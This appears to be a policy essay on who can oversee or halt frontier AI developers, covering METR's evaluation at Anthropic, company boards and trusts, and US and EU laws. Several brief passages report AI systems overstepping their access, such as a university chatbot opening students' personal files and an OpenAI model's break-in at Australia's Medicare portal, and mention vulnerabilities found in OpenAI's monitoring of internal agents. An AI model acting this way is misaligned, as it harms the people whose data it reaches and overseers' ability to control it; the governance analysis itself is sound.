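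Other developers have followed, mostly with statements. Altman promised evaluators employee-like access at OpenAI, and Musk and Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, expressed general support. All the outside work that OpenAI is known to have hosted has been short. METR and Redwood spent six days there on the Hugging Face incident, four more than planned, but could not query the model involved or examine the relevant infrastructure data directly. They also spent three weeks testing OpenAI's monitoring of its internal agents and found vulnerabilities. OpenAI says it has patched those that affected its working systems. METR has not verified this, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), though a team permanently based at OpenAI could have done so.

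The table applies the six questions to METR's position at Anthropic and to the two precedents.

| | Bank examiners | Boeing's representatives before 2020 | METR at Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who appoints them? | The government | Boeing, under FAA supervision | METR picks its staff, but Anthropic picked METR |
| Who pays? | Banks, through compulsory fees | Boeing | Not Anthropic, though it supplies free use of its models |
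| What may they see? | All of a bank's affairs | The work they certify | Most of what Anthropic's risk team sees, with limits |
| May they publish? | Rarely | No, they report to the FAA | Yes, after redactions |
| Can they stop work? | Yes, through their agency | They can refuse approval, and the FAA can ground aircraft | No |
| Can the company end it? | No, but it may be able to change regulator | No, if it wants to sell aircraft | Yes |

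METR can speak more freely than a bank examiner and is less tied to the company it evaluates than Boeing's representatives were to Boeing. But unlike METR, bank examiners and Boeing's representatives work on behalf of an agency that can stop the company.

### What METR found, and what it could not show

METR's November assessment is the best test so far of what access can achieve. METR put the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people on it from 12 August to 29 October, so most of the work came before Anthropic announced the new terms. METR saw internal data on unreleased models, but Lorica notes that it did not have unrestricted access to those models or Anthropic's systems.

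The finding that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before rests largely on benchmark scores. METR estimated that these scores had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). It reported that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training on its own, although researchers described "signs of life". AP's (2026) summary, that Anthropic was developing its systems around twice as quickly as a year ago, is broader than METR's claim, which covers only well-specified tasks.

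The access also let METR compare what Anthropic had told the public with what it believed privately. The public version of Anthropic's August risk report described the effect of AI on its research as large, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) explains that the private version was less certain. Its central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this was more likely to be too high than too low, but that the true figure could plausibly exceed two. Using numbers from the private version, METR calculated that one of Anthropic's main indicators implied a speed-up of 1.97. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

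The public statement was literally true, since 1.97 is less than 2. But Anthropic's safety policy set a threshold at a doubling, and readers of the public version could not have known how close the company was to it unless someone who had read both versions told them.

Outsiders still cannot check most of METR's reasoning because Anthropic redacted key intermediate measures, estimates of progress in algorithms, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. METR had the right to disclose that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on them, and it used this right fully. Amodei has proposed that companies should not be able to redact a finding just because it is unfavourable, but his rule would still let them remove commercially sensitive information. Nearly everything about how fast a company is improving its models is commercially sensitive, so this exception could cover most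 of the evidence that rivals and governments would need to trust an agreement on pacing.

METR had also planned to check how Anthropic divided its computing power between safety work and making models more capable, but Anthropic withdrew this part of the assessment before METR had reached any conclusion. That division is among the most useful things an overseer of a race could know. Anthropic may have had an innocent reason, but the episode shows that a developer who can amend the terms of an assessment can remove a topic before the assessor reaches a conclusion about it.

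None of this gave METR the power to stop the work. If METR had concluded that the next training run was too dangerous, it could have told Anthropic and published a warning, but Anthropic could have carried on. Five days after METR published, Anthropic announced that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress, and at the end of the month it paused the general release of new advanced models. Outside scrutiny may well have contributed to both decisions, but Anthropic was free not to make them.

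### Few evaluators, close to the industry

Some critics think such arrangements do more harm than good. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (2026), the blogger SE Gyges argues that METR is not independent, has too few staff, and has no authority that Anthropic cannot revoke. Gyges writes that presenting METR's presence at Anthropic as a real check looks like an attempt to evade oversight. A company that can point to evaluators in its offices may find it easier to argue that it needs no regulator.

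METR itself has disclosed much of the evidence about its ties to AI companies. Some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of these companies, and it works out of a research centre that also hosts people from AI labs. Gyges observes that an accountant who had lived with or dated the people under audit would normally be considered to have a conflict of interest. During the November assessment, one member of METR's team was discussing a job with Anthropic. That person declined the offer, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed the work.

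The two sides have also shared funders. In 2022 the foundation Open Philanthropy recommended about $1.5 million in grants to the Alignment Research Center, from which METR later split off. One of the foundation's chief executives at the time was married to a co-founder of Anthropic. METR took no payment from Anthropic for the November assessment, but it used free tokens (credits for using the company's models), mostly to analyse data. Other developers also give METR access and tokens.

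METR's published findings are the best evidence against the charge that it is too friendly to the companies it evaluates. In May, METR (2026) concluded that an earlier Anthropic risk report did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because it relied on a staff survey that provided little evidence about the overall risk. In November, METR thought it plausible that Anthropic's July models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. But METR acknowledges that its willingness to criticise redactions could affect its future access to companies, and the next evaluator may be less willing to take that risk.

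Excluding everyone with ties to the industry would leave hardly anyone who understands the systems. Charnock and colleagues suggest disclosing conflicts, rotating evaluators between reviews, and making them wait before they join a company they have assessed or one of its competitors. But rotation requires spare evaluators, and few organisations can do this work. If every developer relied on METR, anything METR overlooked would go unnoticed everywhere. Several groups could investigate separately and report to a single body that decides. This would avoid both that problem and the excessive caution that comes from giving each group a veto.

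Giving outsiders deep access creates security risks. METR (2026) disclosed that attackers stole one of its access keys for public models in March and, two months later, tried and failed to reach internal data through a part of the network that METR had exposed by mistake. METR believes they obtained nothing sensitive, but it treated both incidents as near misses. Evaluators who know several developers' secrets will attract more capable attackers. Working on site with company laptops reduces this risk because less information has to leave the building.

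### Proposals for independent audits

Cotra thinks that talk of auditing is premature because companies' statements about loss of control are mostly too vague to verify. She wants outside investigators to work more like scientists, forming hypotheses, producing new evidence, and publishing as much of it as possible. Rival companies could then copy what works, scientists who gain nothing from speed could join the debate, and everyone could see which evaluators were good. By this standard, METR's November assessment fell short where it mattered most, mainly because of Anthropic's redactions.

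Anna August, an AI auditor, would begin with records. A university once hired her to examine a chatbot meant to answer general questions, and she found that it had been opening students' personal files. The engineers had no procedure for recording such an event and simply fixed the fault. *An Inside Look At How To Tame Unstoppable AI* (August, 2026) proposes that developers be required to register their most capable models before deployment, report incidents by a legal deadline, and admit independent auditors to their testing environments. A deadline could have sped up OpenAI's report of the Medicare breach. August stresses that none of these rules requires anyone to slow down. That makes them easier to adopt, but an auditor with only these powers could record a reckless race in detail without being able to stop it.

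Charnock and colleagues offer the most detailed design. Evaluators would work inside developers continuously and publish a full report at least every quarter. Developers could redact only narrow categories of information and would have to explain publicly why they rejected any recommendation. Evaluators would take serious concerns to a named senior employee, then to the board or a similar body, and in exceptional cases to the government. Of these, only the government could compel the developer to act, and Charnock and colleagues admit that this last step may be difficult to establish while participation is voluntary.

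A public body could combine these proposals by choosing the evaluators, paying them from a compulsory levy on every leading developer, and deciding whether to halt a training run based on their findings. Developers could object to a particular evaluator for good reason but could not reject the whole team. This would give the evaluators METR's technical skill and the bank examiner's security, but it would require trusting the public body.

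The rules would also have to settle what happens when evaluators cannot tell whether a system is safe. METR reported that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that both its own researchers and Anthropic's were significantly uncertain about it. If work continues until someone proves the system dangerous, the developer benefits from poor tests. In aviation, by contrast, the manufacturer must show that an airliner is safe before it can fly. Because today's tests are so immature, the choice of who bears the burden of proof might decide more cases than the evidence would.

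## Boards, trusts and founder shares inside the companies

Anthropic's directors can stop the company, while METR can warn the public but has no such power. A company's board can legally order its chief executive to end a training run, and can dismiss a chief executive who refuses. Directors also have a right to see internal records, and they do not need new legislation to act. If directors were independent enough of management, a developer might meet the condition of independent, binding oversight without an outside regulator.

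Whether a company's board can provide independent, binding oversight depends on who appoints the directors, who can remove them, who can change the arrangement, and whether the board would use its power against the executives it works with. Among the leading developers, only OpenAI's board has dismissed its chief executive, and he returned within days.

### The dismissal of Sam Altman

In 2023 the board of a non-profit controlled OpenAI. Its members chose their own successors and had a duty to the non-profit's mission, not to investors. On 17 November they dismissed Altman, saying that he had not been "consistently candid" with them. More than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees then threatened to leave for Microsoft, the company's biggest investor, which had offered them jobs. Altman returned four days after his dismissal, and most of the directors who had removed him left the board, as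 Stokel-Walker (2026) recounts in *As Anthropic Goes Public, Who Has the Power to Stop an AI Company?*

On paper, the board had almost complete power, and Altman had no special shares that could block his removal. But the board needed employees to do the research and Microsoft to supply money and computing power, and both could go elsewhere. If the employees had left, they would have carried on much the same work at a company the board did not control.

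An independent review later found that a breakdown in trust, not concerns about safety, had led to the dismissal. Employees might have backed directors who showed them evidence of a dangerous model, but these directors explained very little. Many employees also had money at stake because they were about to get a chance to sell shares at a valuation of about $86 billion. The crisis is therefore weak evidence of how staff would react to a real safety emergency, but much better evidence that a board cannot rely on its legal powers alone.

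The board also struggled to find out what the company was doing. Helen Toner, one of the directors who voted to dismiss Altman, later said the board had learned of ChatGPT's release from Twitter.

### OpenAI's Foundation and its safety committee

In October 2025 OpenAI turned its business into a public benefit corporation. The directors of such a company must balance shareholders' financial interests against a stated public mission and the interests of the people the company affects. OpenAI's non-profit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, kept 26% of the shares and control of the board.

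OpenAI needed the attorneys general of Delaware, where it is incorporated, and California, where it is based, not to object. Both supervise charities, and they set conditions:

- The Foundation can appoint and remove every director of the company.
- On safety and security, the company's directors may consider only the mission, not shareholders' profits.
- The Foundation's Safety and Security Committee can halt the release of a model, even one that meets the company's own safety thresholds.
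- The committee's chair may not sit on the company's board, and within a year a second Foundation director had to be separate from it too.
- OpenAI must tell the attorneys general in advance about major changes to its governance.

These terms are much stronger than those OpenAI's board had in 2023, when the company did not have to tell anyone outside it about a change in its structure. The people are also well qualified. Zico Kolter, who chairs the committee, is a professor of machine learning. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who once worked at OpenAI, joined the Foundation's board in September 2026 and attends the company's board meetings without a vote.

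However, the committee's clearest power may come too late, because it covers releases but not internal testing, where the Hugging Face break-in began. The committee also has to step in after Altman or his delegate has decided that a model is safe enough to release. It is not publicly known to have halted a release.

Many of the Foundation's directors also sit on the company's board, and Altman was one of them when the new structure took effect. Ellen Aprill, a specialist in non-profit law, told Stokel-Walker that the settlement was better than earlier proposals, which would have left the non-profit mainly handing out grants. But she thought directors with both roles would find it hard "not to be dazzled by the potential for profits". The Foundation also has a conflict of interest, because its shares pay for its charitable work and halting an important model could cost it billions of dollars.

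OpenAI may also try to loosen the terms. One observer told Fortune (2026) that he would not be surprised if the company asked the attorneys general to modify the agreement, should its structure make it hard to go public at a good valuation. OpenAI would need the two states' consent to change the agreement, whereas it can rewrite its Preparedness Framework by itself.

Musk, a founder and donor, sued in 2024 to enforce OpenAI's original mission. In March 2025 a federal judge refused to block the company's restructuring while the case continued. OpenAI adopted its new structure that October, and it was still in place in November 2026. A founder or donor may win something in court, but a case that takes years is too slow to stop a training run.

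### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic is a public benefit corporation too. This allows its directors to put the mission ahead of profit, but it doesn't stop investors from replacing them with directors who won't. Anthropic therefore added a trust. Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023), written by lawyers who worked on the design, describes a special class of shares that lets the trustees elect a gradually increasing number of directors. In *The Long-Term Benefit Trust*, Anthropic says it wanted directors to have the right incentives when their decisions would have effects far beyond the company.

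The Long-Term Benefit Trust now elects and can remove four of Anthropic's seven directors. One of those four seats requires additional approval, so the Trust may be able to fill only three freely. The trustees receive a salary but no shares. Zinner (2026), in *Anthropic After the IPO*, explains that they serve one-year terms, which they can renew without limit, and choose new trustees by majority vote after notifying a committee of Anthropic's board.

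Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November 2026. Before the listing, the company gave its founders their own special share. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed with the American securities regulator, sets out five classes of shares.

| Class | Who holds it | Claim on profits | Votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public and others, including the founders | Yes | 49.9% of the general vote |
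| F | A company belonging to seven co-founders | No | 50.1% of the general vote |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | No | Elects and removes a majority of the board |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | No | Certain limited matters |
| N | Mainly business partners, such as Amazon and Google | Yes | None, except where the law requires |

The general vote elects the other three directors and settles most questions that go to shareholders. Because one share carries 50.1% of that vote, the founders would win even if every other shareholder voted against them, and they could give away 98% of their shares and keep control. *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) puts each founder's holding at about 240 million Class A shares, which comes to roughly a tenth of the company for all seven combined.

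Any four of Anthropic's seven founders can cast the founders' vote, Wise (2026) points out in *Anthropic IPO Live*, so Dario Amodei and his sister Daniela, the company's president, would need two others. If fewer than four agree, the special share follows the split among Class A votes. The share disappears after 90 days with fewer than three founders at the company.

### From the trustees to a training run

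The trustees cannot order Anthropic to stop training a model. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) notes that the filing denies them any authority over daily management or strategy. To stop the training, they would have to persuade the directors they had elected, or replace those directors with others who would act.

Those directors would then have to outvote the rest of the board. If all seven seats are filled, the Trust's four directors can win four votes to three, but they lose if one of them sides with management.

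In October 2026 the directors chosen by Anthropic's Trust might have been unable to halt a training run even if they all voted to. One of the Trust's seats had been empty since a director resigned in May, which left three directors chosen by the Trust and three chosen by others. *Anthropic's corporate structure*, by the pseudonymous writer loops (2026), explains that the charter then in force let the chief executive break a tie unless he had a conflict of interest in the vote. If the other three directors had opposed the halt, Amodei, the chief executive, could have decided the matter himself. The Trust could have prevented this by filling the seat.

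The board would also have to know there was something to stop. It has a safety and risk committee, whose members in October were Vas Narasimhan, head of the drug company Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former White House official, according to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* But Kevin Frazier, a law scholar at the University of Texas, told Stokel-Walker that he had seen no explicit requirement for management to defer to the board on whether to release a dangerous model.

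The trustees can learn about danger by requesting outside reviews of Anthropic's risk reports. Anthropic must also notify the Trust before certain actions, such as transferring a sufficiently capable model to someone else.

The trustees are distinguished but are not AI specialists. The chair, Neil "Buddy" Shah, runs a global health organisation. Richard Fontaine heads a national security think tank, Ben Bernanke chaired the Federal Reserve, and Christopher Stubbs is a Harvard physicist who joined in October. The fifth seat was vacant when Anthropic filed its S-1. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) concludes that the Trust looks like a body for good corporate governance rather than AI safety.

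This criticism is fair but incomplete. Bernanke led the Federal Reserve through the 2008 financial crisis, and experience making unpopular decisions under pressure may be rarer than machine learning experience. Trustees can also hire technical advisers more easily than they can learn to make such decisions. But without technical staff who answer to them, they would have to rely on Anthropic or its chosen evaluators to explain why a model was dangerous.

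### Who can overrule the Trust?

Neither the founders nor public investors can use the general vote to replace the Trust's four directors, because Class T elects them separately. It is still disputed whether some combination of shareholders can change or abolish the Trust.

When Anthropic created its Long-Term Benefit Trust in 2023, it said a large enough supermajority of shareholders could change the Trust's powers without the trustees' consent. It presented this as a safeguard in case an untried arrangement went wrong. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* objected that the company had not published the details and had not shown that the Trust could do anything shareholders disliked. In June 2026, Fortune reported on a paper that preferred Anthropic's structure to OpenAI's but warned that a supermajority of investors could terminate the Trust.

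In the charter that Anthropic adopted in September, loops found no clause that would let shareholders override the Trust. The charter let Anthropic convert the Trust's special share into an ordinary one, but only with the Trust's consent. Any power to abolish the Trust therefore had to be in the trust agreement, which Anthropic had not published. A separate voting agreement, also unpublished, might restrict whom the Trust could appoint.

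The October filing led Mowshowitz to a different conclusion: the founders and employees together can overrule the Trust.

These accounts do not necessarily conflict, because Anthropic changed its structure between them. The September charter had neither the founders' special share nor the employees' voting shares, and loops expected another amendment before the listing. The filing says employees will vote only on certain limited matters, which could plausibly include the Trust's powers. Mowshowitz's reading therefore seems the better guide to the present structure. It is less clear how large a majority of employees the founders would need, and the difference between half and nearly all is important.

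If Mowshowitz is right, the Trust is strongest against a chief executive who has lost the confidence of colleagues, and weakest when the founders and most of the staff sincerely believe they should go ahead and the trustees disagree. The second case is the one that worries people who distrust a developer's own judgment. Employees at Anthropic may be able to vote, whereas those at OpenAI in 2023 could only threaten to leave.

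There may be a good reason for the override. Trustees who choose their own successors could become incompetent or misuse their power over an extremely valuable company, and someone should be able to correct them. But a public authority could do this with less of a conflict of interest than the people the trustees are supposed to restrain.

Investors knew little about these terms until shortly before the listing. Four days before the October filing, Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a Wall Street Journal report in German, described the Trust's rules as undisclosed. This secrecy makes it harder for the Trust to deter anyone. A chief executive who knows the trustees can act has a reason to be careful, but outsiders cannot rely on a power whose limits they do not know.

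### Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI and Alibaba

Other developers have less elaborate arrangements. Google bought DeepMind in 2014, and Demis Hassabis, who runs it, answers to Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai. Unlike Altman and Amodei, Hassabis therefore has a boss who could order him to stop. DeepMind's founders spent years asking for a more independent legal structure, but Google ended the talks in 2021.

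Pichai in turn answers to the board of Alphabet, Google's parent company. Its founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, control about half of all votes through shares that carry ten votes each. This chain of command would work well to restrain a reckless laboratory inside a cautious company. It offers little protection if Google as a whole decides to race, because everyone in the chain works for Alphabet or owns a large part of it.

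Mark Zuckerberg is Meta's chief executive and chairs its board. Rijo (2026) reports in *Meta's forecasts show it must raise hundreds of billions* that Meta can sell new non-voting shares to pay for AI while Zuckerberg keeps 60.6% of the vote. Directors could object to his plans, but he has enough votes to replace them.

Musk has a similar position at xAI, which became part of his rocket company, SpaceX, in 2026. When SpaceX went public in June, its share structure gave him extra votes. Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power For Founders Ahead of IPO* compares that structure with Meta's. A legal mission is a weak restraint if the person it restrains can remove it. xAI started as a benefit corporation with a duty to the public, but it gave up that status in 2024.

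Alibaba, a leading Chinese developer, has an arrangement that resembles Anthropic's Trust. A group called the Alibaba Partnership nominates a majority of the board and elects its own new members. If shareholders reject one of its nominees, it can appoint someone else temporarily. Shareholders can take these rights away only with 95% of the votes at a meeting. But the partners are senior managers of Alibaba and its affiliates, so the arrangement protects them from shareholders without giving the public any protection from their decisions.

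| Developer | Who chooses the board? | Who can change the arrangement? | Has the board stopped the chief executive? |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | The Foundation | OpenAI, but the states' conditions limit it | It dismissed Altman in 2023, and he returned in four days |
| Anthropic | The Trust chooses four directors, the founders' vote three | Disputed, but probably the founders and employees together | No known case |
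| Google DeepMind | Alphabet's shareholders, with about half the votes held by two founders | The same shareholders | No known case |
| Meta | Zuckerberg | Zuckerberg, in practice | No known case |
| xAI | Musk, in practice | Musk, in practice | No known case |
| Alibaba | The Partnership nominates a majority | Shareholders with 95% of the votes cast | No known case |

In every case but Alibaba's, the people who choose the board can also remove its members. At Alibaba, shareholders vote on directors, but the Partnership can refill a seat with its own choice.

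The absence of known cases doesn't prove that boards have never restrained anyone, because directors often work in private and a chief executive may drop a plan after hearing that the board would oppose it. But an outsider cannot tell a board that management listens to from one that never objects.

### Protection from investors

The case for founder control is that investors may want a company to move faster than its founders think safe. Tech investors have usually accepted founder control. Data from Jay Ritter, a finance professor, show that tech companies with more than one class of shares beat comparable stocks by about 19 percentage points in their first three years on the market, while those with a single class trailed them by 2.4 points. Tian (2026) notes in *SpaceX's supervoting shares put a decades-old governance debate back in play* that Alphabet's founders used their votes to back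 decade-long projects that paid off, though founders elsewhere have used theirs to prolong failure.

These results concern profits, and may arise only because successful founders are better able to demand special shares. They are weak evidence about whether founder control makes a dangerous technology safer.

Anthropic's November pause on general releases is a more relevant example, because it came 11 days after the company's shares began trading. Shareholders who disliked the pause could sell, but they could not vote the founders out. A chief executive with less protection might have found it harder to pause releases so soon after raising money from the public.

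Founder control would also protect a decision by the founders to race. Some investors might prefer caution, because a disaster could bring ruinous lawsuits or destroy the company, but Anthropic's founders can outvote them too. Founder control makes a company more likely to do what its founders want, so it improves safety only to the extent that their judgment is good.

This structure does not remove financial pressure either. Anthropic raised about $117 billion, after costs, from its listing and a private share sale. Zinner reports that it has also committed to spending roughly $900 billion over many years, nearly all on computing power and other infrastructure, with $70.7 billion due in the 12 months after September 2026. Google, Nvidia and other suppliers bought non-voting shares, and some suppliers have contracts that set when Anthropic can draw on financing or what happens if it misses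 rent. Zinner finds no evidence that suppliers have used these contracts to influence Anthropic. But the company needs revenue from customers to pay for its computing power, so trustees who wanted a long pause would have to consider how it would pay its bills.

A public mission gives directors a legal defense against investors who complain about such a pause, but it gives the public much less legal protection. Under Delaware law, shareholders with a sufficient stake can sue a public benefit corporation's directors for failing to balance the competing interests, and in a listed company $2 million of shares is enough. People the company's AI puts at risk cannot sue on that basis unless they hold such a stake.

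### Can a company build its own overseer?

None of these bodies provides independent and binding oversight. OpenAI's safety committee comes closest to having binding power, because it can halt a release and the company has promised two state governments to respect that power. But the committee is less independent, since it belongs to a Foundation that shares directors with the company and owns a quarter of the company. Anthropic's trustees are more independent because they hold no shares and choose their own successors. However, they cannot give orders, and the people they oversee may be able to overrule them. At Meta and xAI, no internal body could stop the founder without his agreement.

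A company could do better by publishing every agreement that limits its overseers, giving them a fixed budget and their own full-time technical staff, and extending their power to training and internal use of its models. Embedded evaluators could report to them directly, so evidence of danger would reach people able to act on it. If a court or public agency chose new overseers and had to approve any change in the rules, founders and employees could not take back that power when they disliked a decision.

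Such a body might be better than a distant regulator in some respects, because it would know the company well, could act within hours and would not need to understand the whole industry. But its independence would come from the outside court or agency. Without that outside authority, the company's owners would always be able to change the rules, even if they had made doing so slow and embarrassing.

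Anthropic's mission could also limit what its trustees were willing to forbid. The company's legal purpose is to develop and maintain advanced AI responsibly for humanity's benefit. Trustees could use this to insist on more care, but they might find it harder to conclude that nobody should build a certain kind of system yet. An overseer with a duty to the public would not have to start by assuming that Anthropic should build it.

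The 2023 crisis at OpenAI showed that a company's governance rules bind only that company, a limit that better drafting cannot remove. OpenAI's employees could threaten to continue their work at Microsoft because no rule stopped Microsoft from hiring them. Even perfect trustees at Anthropic could halt only Anthropic, and researchers who disagreed with the decision could move to a rival whose founder answered to nobody.

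## Laws and government powers over developers

A law can bind every developer, which no company's board can do. In May 2023 OpenAI's leaders asked for an international authority that could inspect the most powerful systems, require audits and restrict their use. They suggested that individual countries could try parts of the idea first. Three and a half years later, several governments have rules for developers. In June 2026 the American government forced two of the world's most capable models off the market, but no American or European law expressly lets an official stop a training run.

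### California, New York and the European Union

California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026. It applies to developers that train a model with more than 10^26 computing operations, and its main duties fall on those with annual revenue above $500 million. These companies must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk, which is roughly the risk that a single incident kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does over $1 billion of damage. They must publish a report with each new frontier model and regularly send the state a summary of the catastrophic risks they see in their internal use of AI. The law also protects employees who report dangers.

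SB 53 makes a company's safety framework partly enforceable, because a large developer can be fined for breaking the one it has published. However, the company writes the framework and can change it, as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. A developer could therefore lawfully drop a promise to pause by publishing the change and explaining why.

The duty to report incidents is also narrow. A developer has 15 days to report a "critical safety incident", or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. But a loss of control counts only if it causes death or bodily injury, and a model's deception of its developer to get around controls counts only if it shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. OpenAI's break-in at Australia's Medicare portal might not have qualified, since nobody is known to have been hurt.

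New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, gives developers only 72 hours to report an incident and sets up an oversight office inside the state's financial regulator. The much stricter version that the legislature passed in 2025 would have banned developers from deploying a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, with fines of up to $30 million for repeat violations. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill on the understanding that the legislature would amend it to resemble California's law, and the amendments removed the ban. Amodei writes that Anthropic supported the New York and California laws, along with a similar one in Illinois, because he thought the risks were still too unclear in 2025 for anything stricter than transparency.

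The European Union's AI Act is the strongest of the three. It presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 operations poses a systemic risk. The developer must test such a model, reduce the risks, secure it against theft and report serious incidents without undue delay. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce these duties. It can demand access to a model, appoint independent experts to evaluate it, and order the developer to restrict it or withdraw it from the European market.

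| | SB 53 (California) | RAISE Act (New York) | AI Act (EU) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status | In force since January 2026 | Takes effect in January 2027 | Duties since August 2025, enforcement since August 2026 |
| Time to report an incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours | Without undue delay |
| Highest fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations | 3% of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher |
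| Can officials block a release? | No | No | Yes, in the EU |
| Can officials stop training? | No express power | No express power | No express power |

The American fines are tiny for companies this size. Anthropic's spending commitments for the year after September 2026 come to $70.7 billion, so a $1 million fine equals about seven minutes of that spending. A European fine could hurt, since 3% of $50 billion in revenue would be $1.5 billion. A violation might do more damage in a lawsuit or a stock-market filing than the fine would.

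Most of the AI Act's duties apply to models that a company puts on the market, and the Act exempts research and development before that point. The Commission has tried to close part of this gap with a voluntary code of practice, which OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed and Meta refused to sign. Companies that sign its safety chapter promise to continue developing a model only if they judge its systemic risks acceptable. This promise covers training, but the companies set the criteria for acceptable risk. A developer could also keep its best model for its own researchers and never sell it in Europe, in which case the Commission would have no model to withdraw from the market.

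The state laws may not last. In December 2025 President Trump signed an order that aims to help the United States win the AI race by pre-empting or penalising burdensome state rules, according to the law firm DWT (2025). A president cannot repeal a state law, so the order relies on lawsuits and threats to withhold federal money. DWT expects the states to challenge it in court.

### The June order and the withdrawal

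Six months later, the administration set up a federal process through the executive order of 2 June 2026. Just Security's *AI ‘Regulation’ in the Chokepoint State* describes its two steps. First, the National Security Agency (NSA) uses classified benchmarks to assess the hacking abilities of a model under development and decides whether to designate it a "covered frontier model". Second, the developer of a designated model gives the government access to it for up to 30 days before releasing it to "trusted partners", whom the government and the developer choose together. An earlier plan had allowed 90 days, which companies thought was too long.

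The order does not define "trusted partner" or specify when anyone else gets the model. Participation is voluntary, and the order disclaims any power to require a licence. Just Security argues that the administration had little choice, because the order invokes no statute and the courts would quickly block a compulsory scheme without one. Olaizola Rosenblat (2026), in *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight*, considers the order a workable basis for regulation whose only failing is that it is not mandatory.

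On 12 June, ten days after the administration signed it, the Commerce Department used its statutory powers to apply export controls to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models. Brennan Center (2026) calls the measure a chaotic ban on foreigners using Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic had launched three days earlier. American export law can treat giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export. A company that cannot check every user's nationality has to shut everyone out, which probably explains why Americans lost access too. The models returned on 1 July, after 19 days.

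At the government's request, OpenAI then released GPT-5.6 on 26 June only to a small group of partners, after telling the government who they were. Altman called this "bad news", because OpenAI had planned an open launch. RANE (2026), a risk-analysis firm, quotes OpenAI as hoping that such a process would not become the long-term default. On 8 July Axios reported that the administration had approved a broad launch.

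*The US now has a de facto model licensing system* (Lee, 2026) treats the OpenAI case as showing that the government had not merely singled out Anthropic. *What Should Be Done* (Foundation for American Innovation, 2026) also describes a de facto licensing system, which its writer had predicted when Trump signed the order. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026), in the legal publication Lawfare, uses the same description and points out that the framework behind the system is still unpublished, so outsiders don't know which models it covers. The administration reportedly finished the framework in early August.

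"Licensing" is a fair description of the effect on releases, but not clearly of the effect on training. Although OpenAI's cooperation was formally voluntary, it came two weeks after the government had shown what it could do to a company's best products. The June controls took models away from the public, but they are not known to have limited what Anthropic could train next or how it could use its models internally. The NSA's test for designation also concerns hacking, so a model that was bad at hacking but good at automating AI research might not be designated.

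### The White House accord

By September the companies themselves were warning about the pace, and Trump invited their leaders to the White House. On 29 September he signed an accord with six executives: Amodei, Zuckerberg, Google's Pichai, Musk (for xAI), OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia. webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026) follows the text closely. Each company is to set up four layers of control:

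1. Internal controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, covering cyber, biological and chemical threats, and that keep models from hacking other systems.
2. An internal team that checks whether these controls work and makes sure that someone fixes any problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator who assesses the same thing.
4. An independent committee of the board that receives reports from the other three layers and sees that problems are dealt with.

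The companies also agreed to meet regularly to update their standards. According to the text, it may make sense to turn these steps into law "over time".

Unlike the AI Act, the accord clearly covers training. But its auditors are supposed to check whether a company's controls are "operating as intended", and the company decides what it intends, so an auditor could truthfully report that every control at a reckless developer was working as designed. The accord sets no level of risk at which work must stop and gives the auditor no power to stop it. The board committee comes closest to having that power, but Zuckerberg and Musk can in practice replace the directors who would sit on it. Wheeler (2026), in *Trump’s ‘morally binding’ AI pact is not enough*, objects that the companies remain free to define the scope and scale of their own oversight.

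The safety accord between Trump and six AI companies carries no penalties. Mascellino (2026) reports in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* that it creates no new regulatory requirements, and that Trump told reporters AI firms should police themselves. Asked about enforcement against bad actors, Trump named the Department of Justice, the FBI and the CIA. Duball notes in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that he did not mention the Federal Trade Commission (FTC). The FTC is the agency best placed to give a voluntary pledge some legal force, because it can treat a company's broken public promise as deception of its customers.

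The signatories disagreed about whether the accord was enough. Basu (2026) reports in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* that Amodei and Zuckerberg both called it a start, while David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, treated it as the job done. Londono (2026), writing for the libertarian Cato Institute, welcomes it in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* as in many ways a positive step towards self-regulation. It is probably an improvement for a company that had no outside evaluator, but it changed very little for Anthropic, which had already promised more.

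An AI bill was blocked in the Senate on the day of the accord. House Speaker Mike Johnson told reporters that new technology had made the recommendations of the House AI task force obsolete and that consensus was "elusive". Rubio-Licht (2026) reports in *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* that two other proposals, the FRONTIER Act and the AI Kill Switch Act, are before Congress, and that OpenAI is backing the first.

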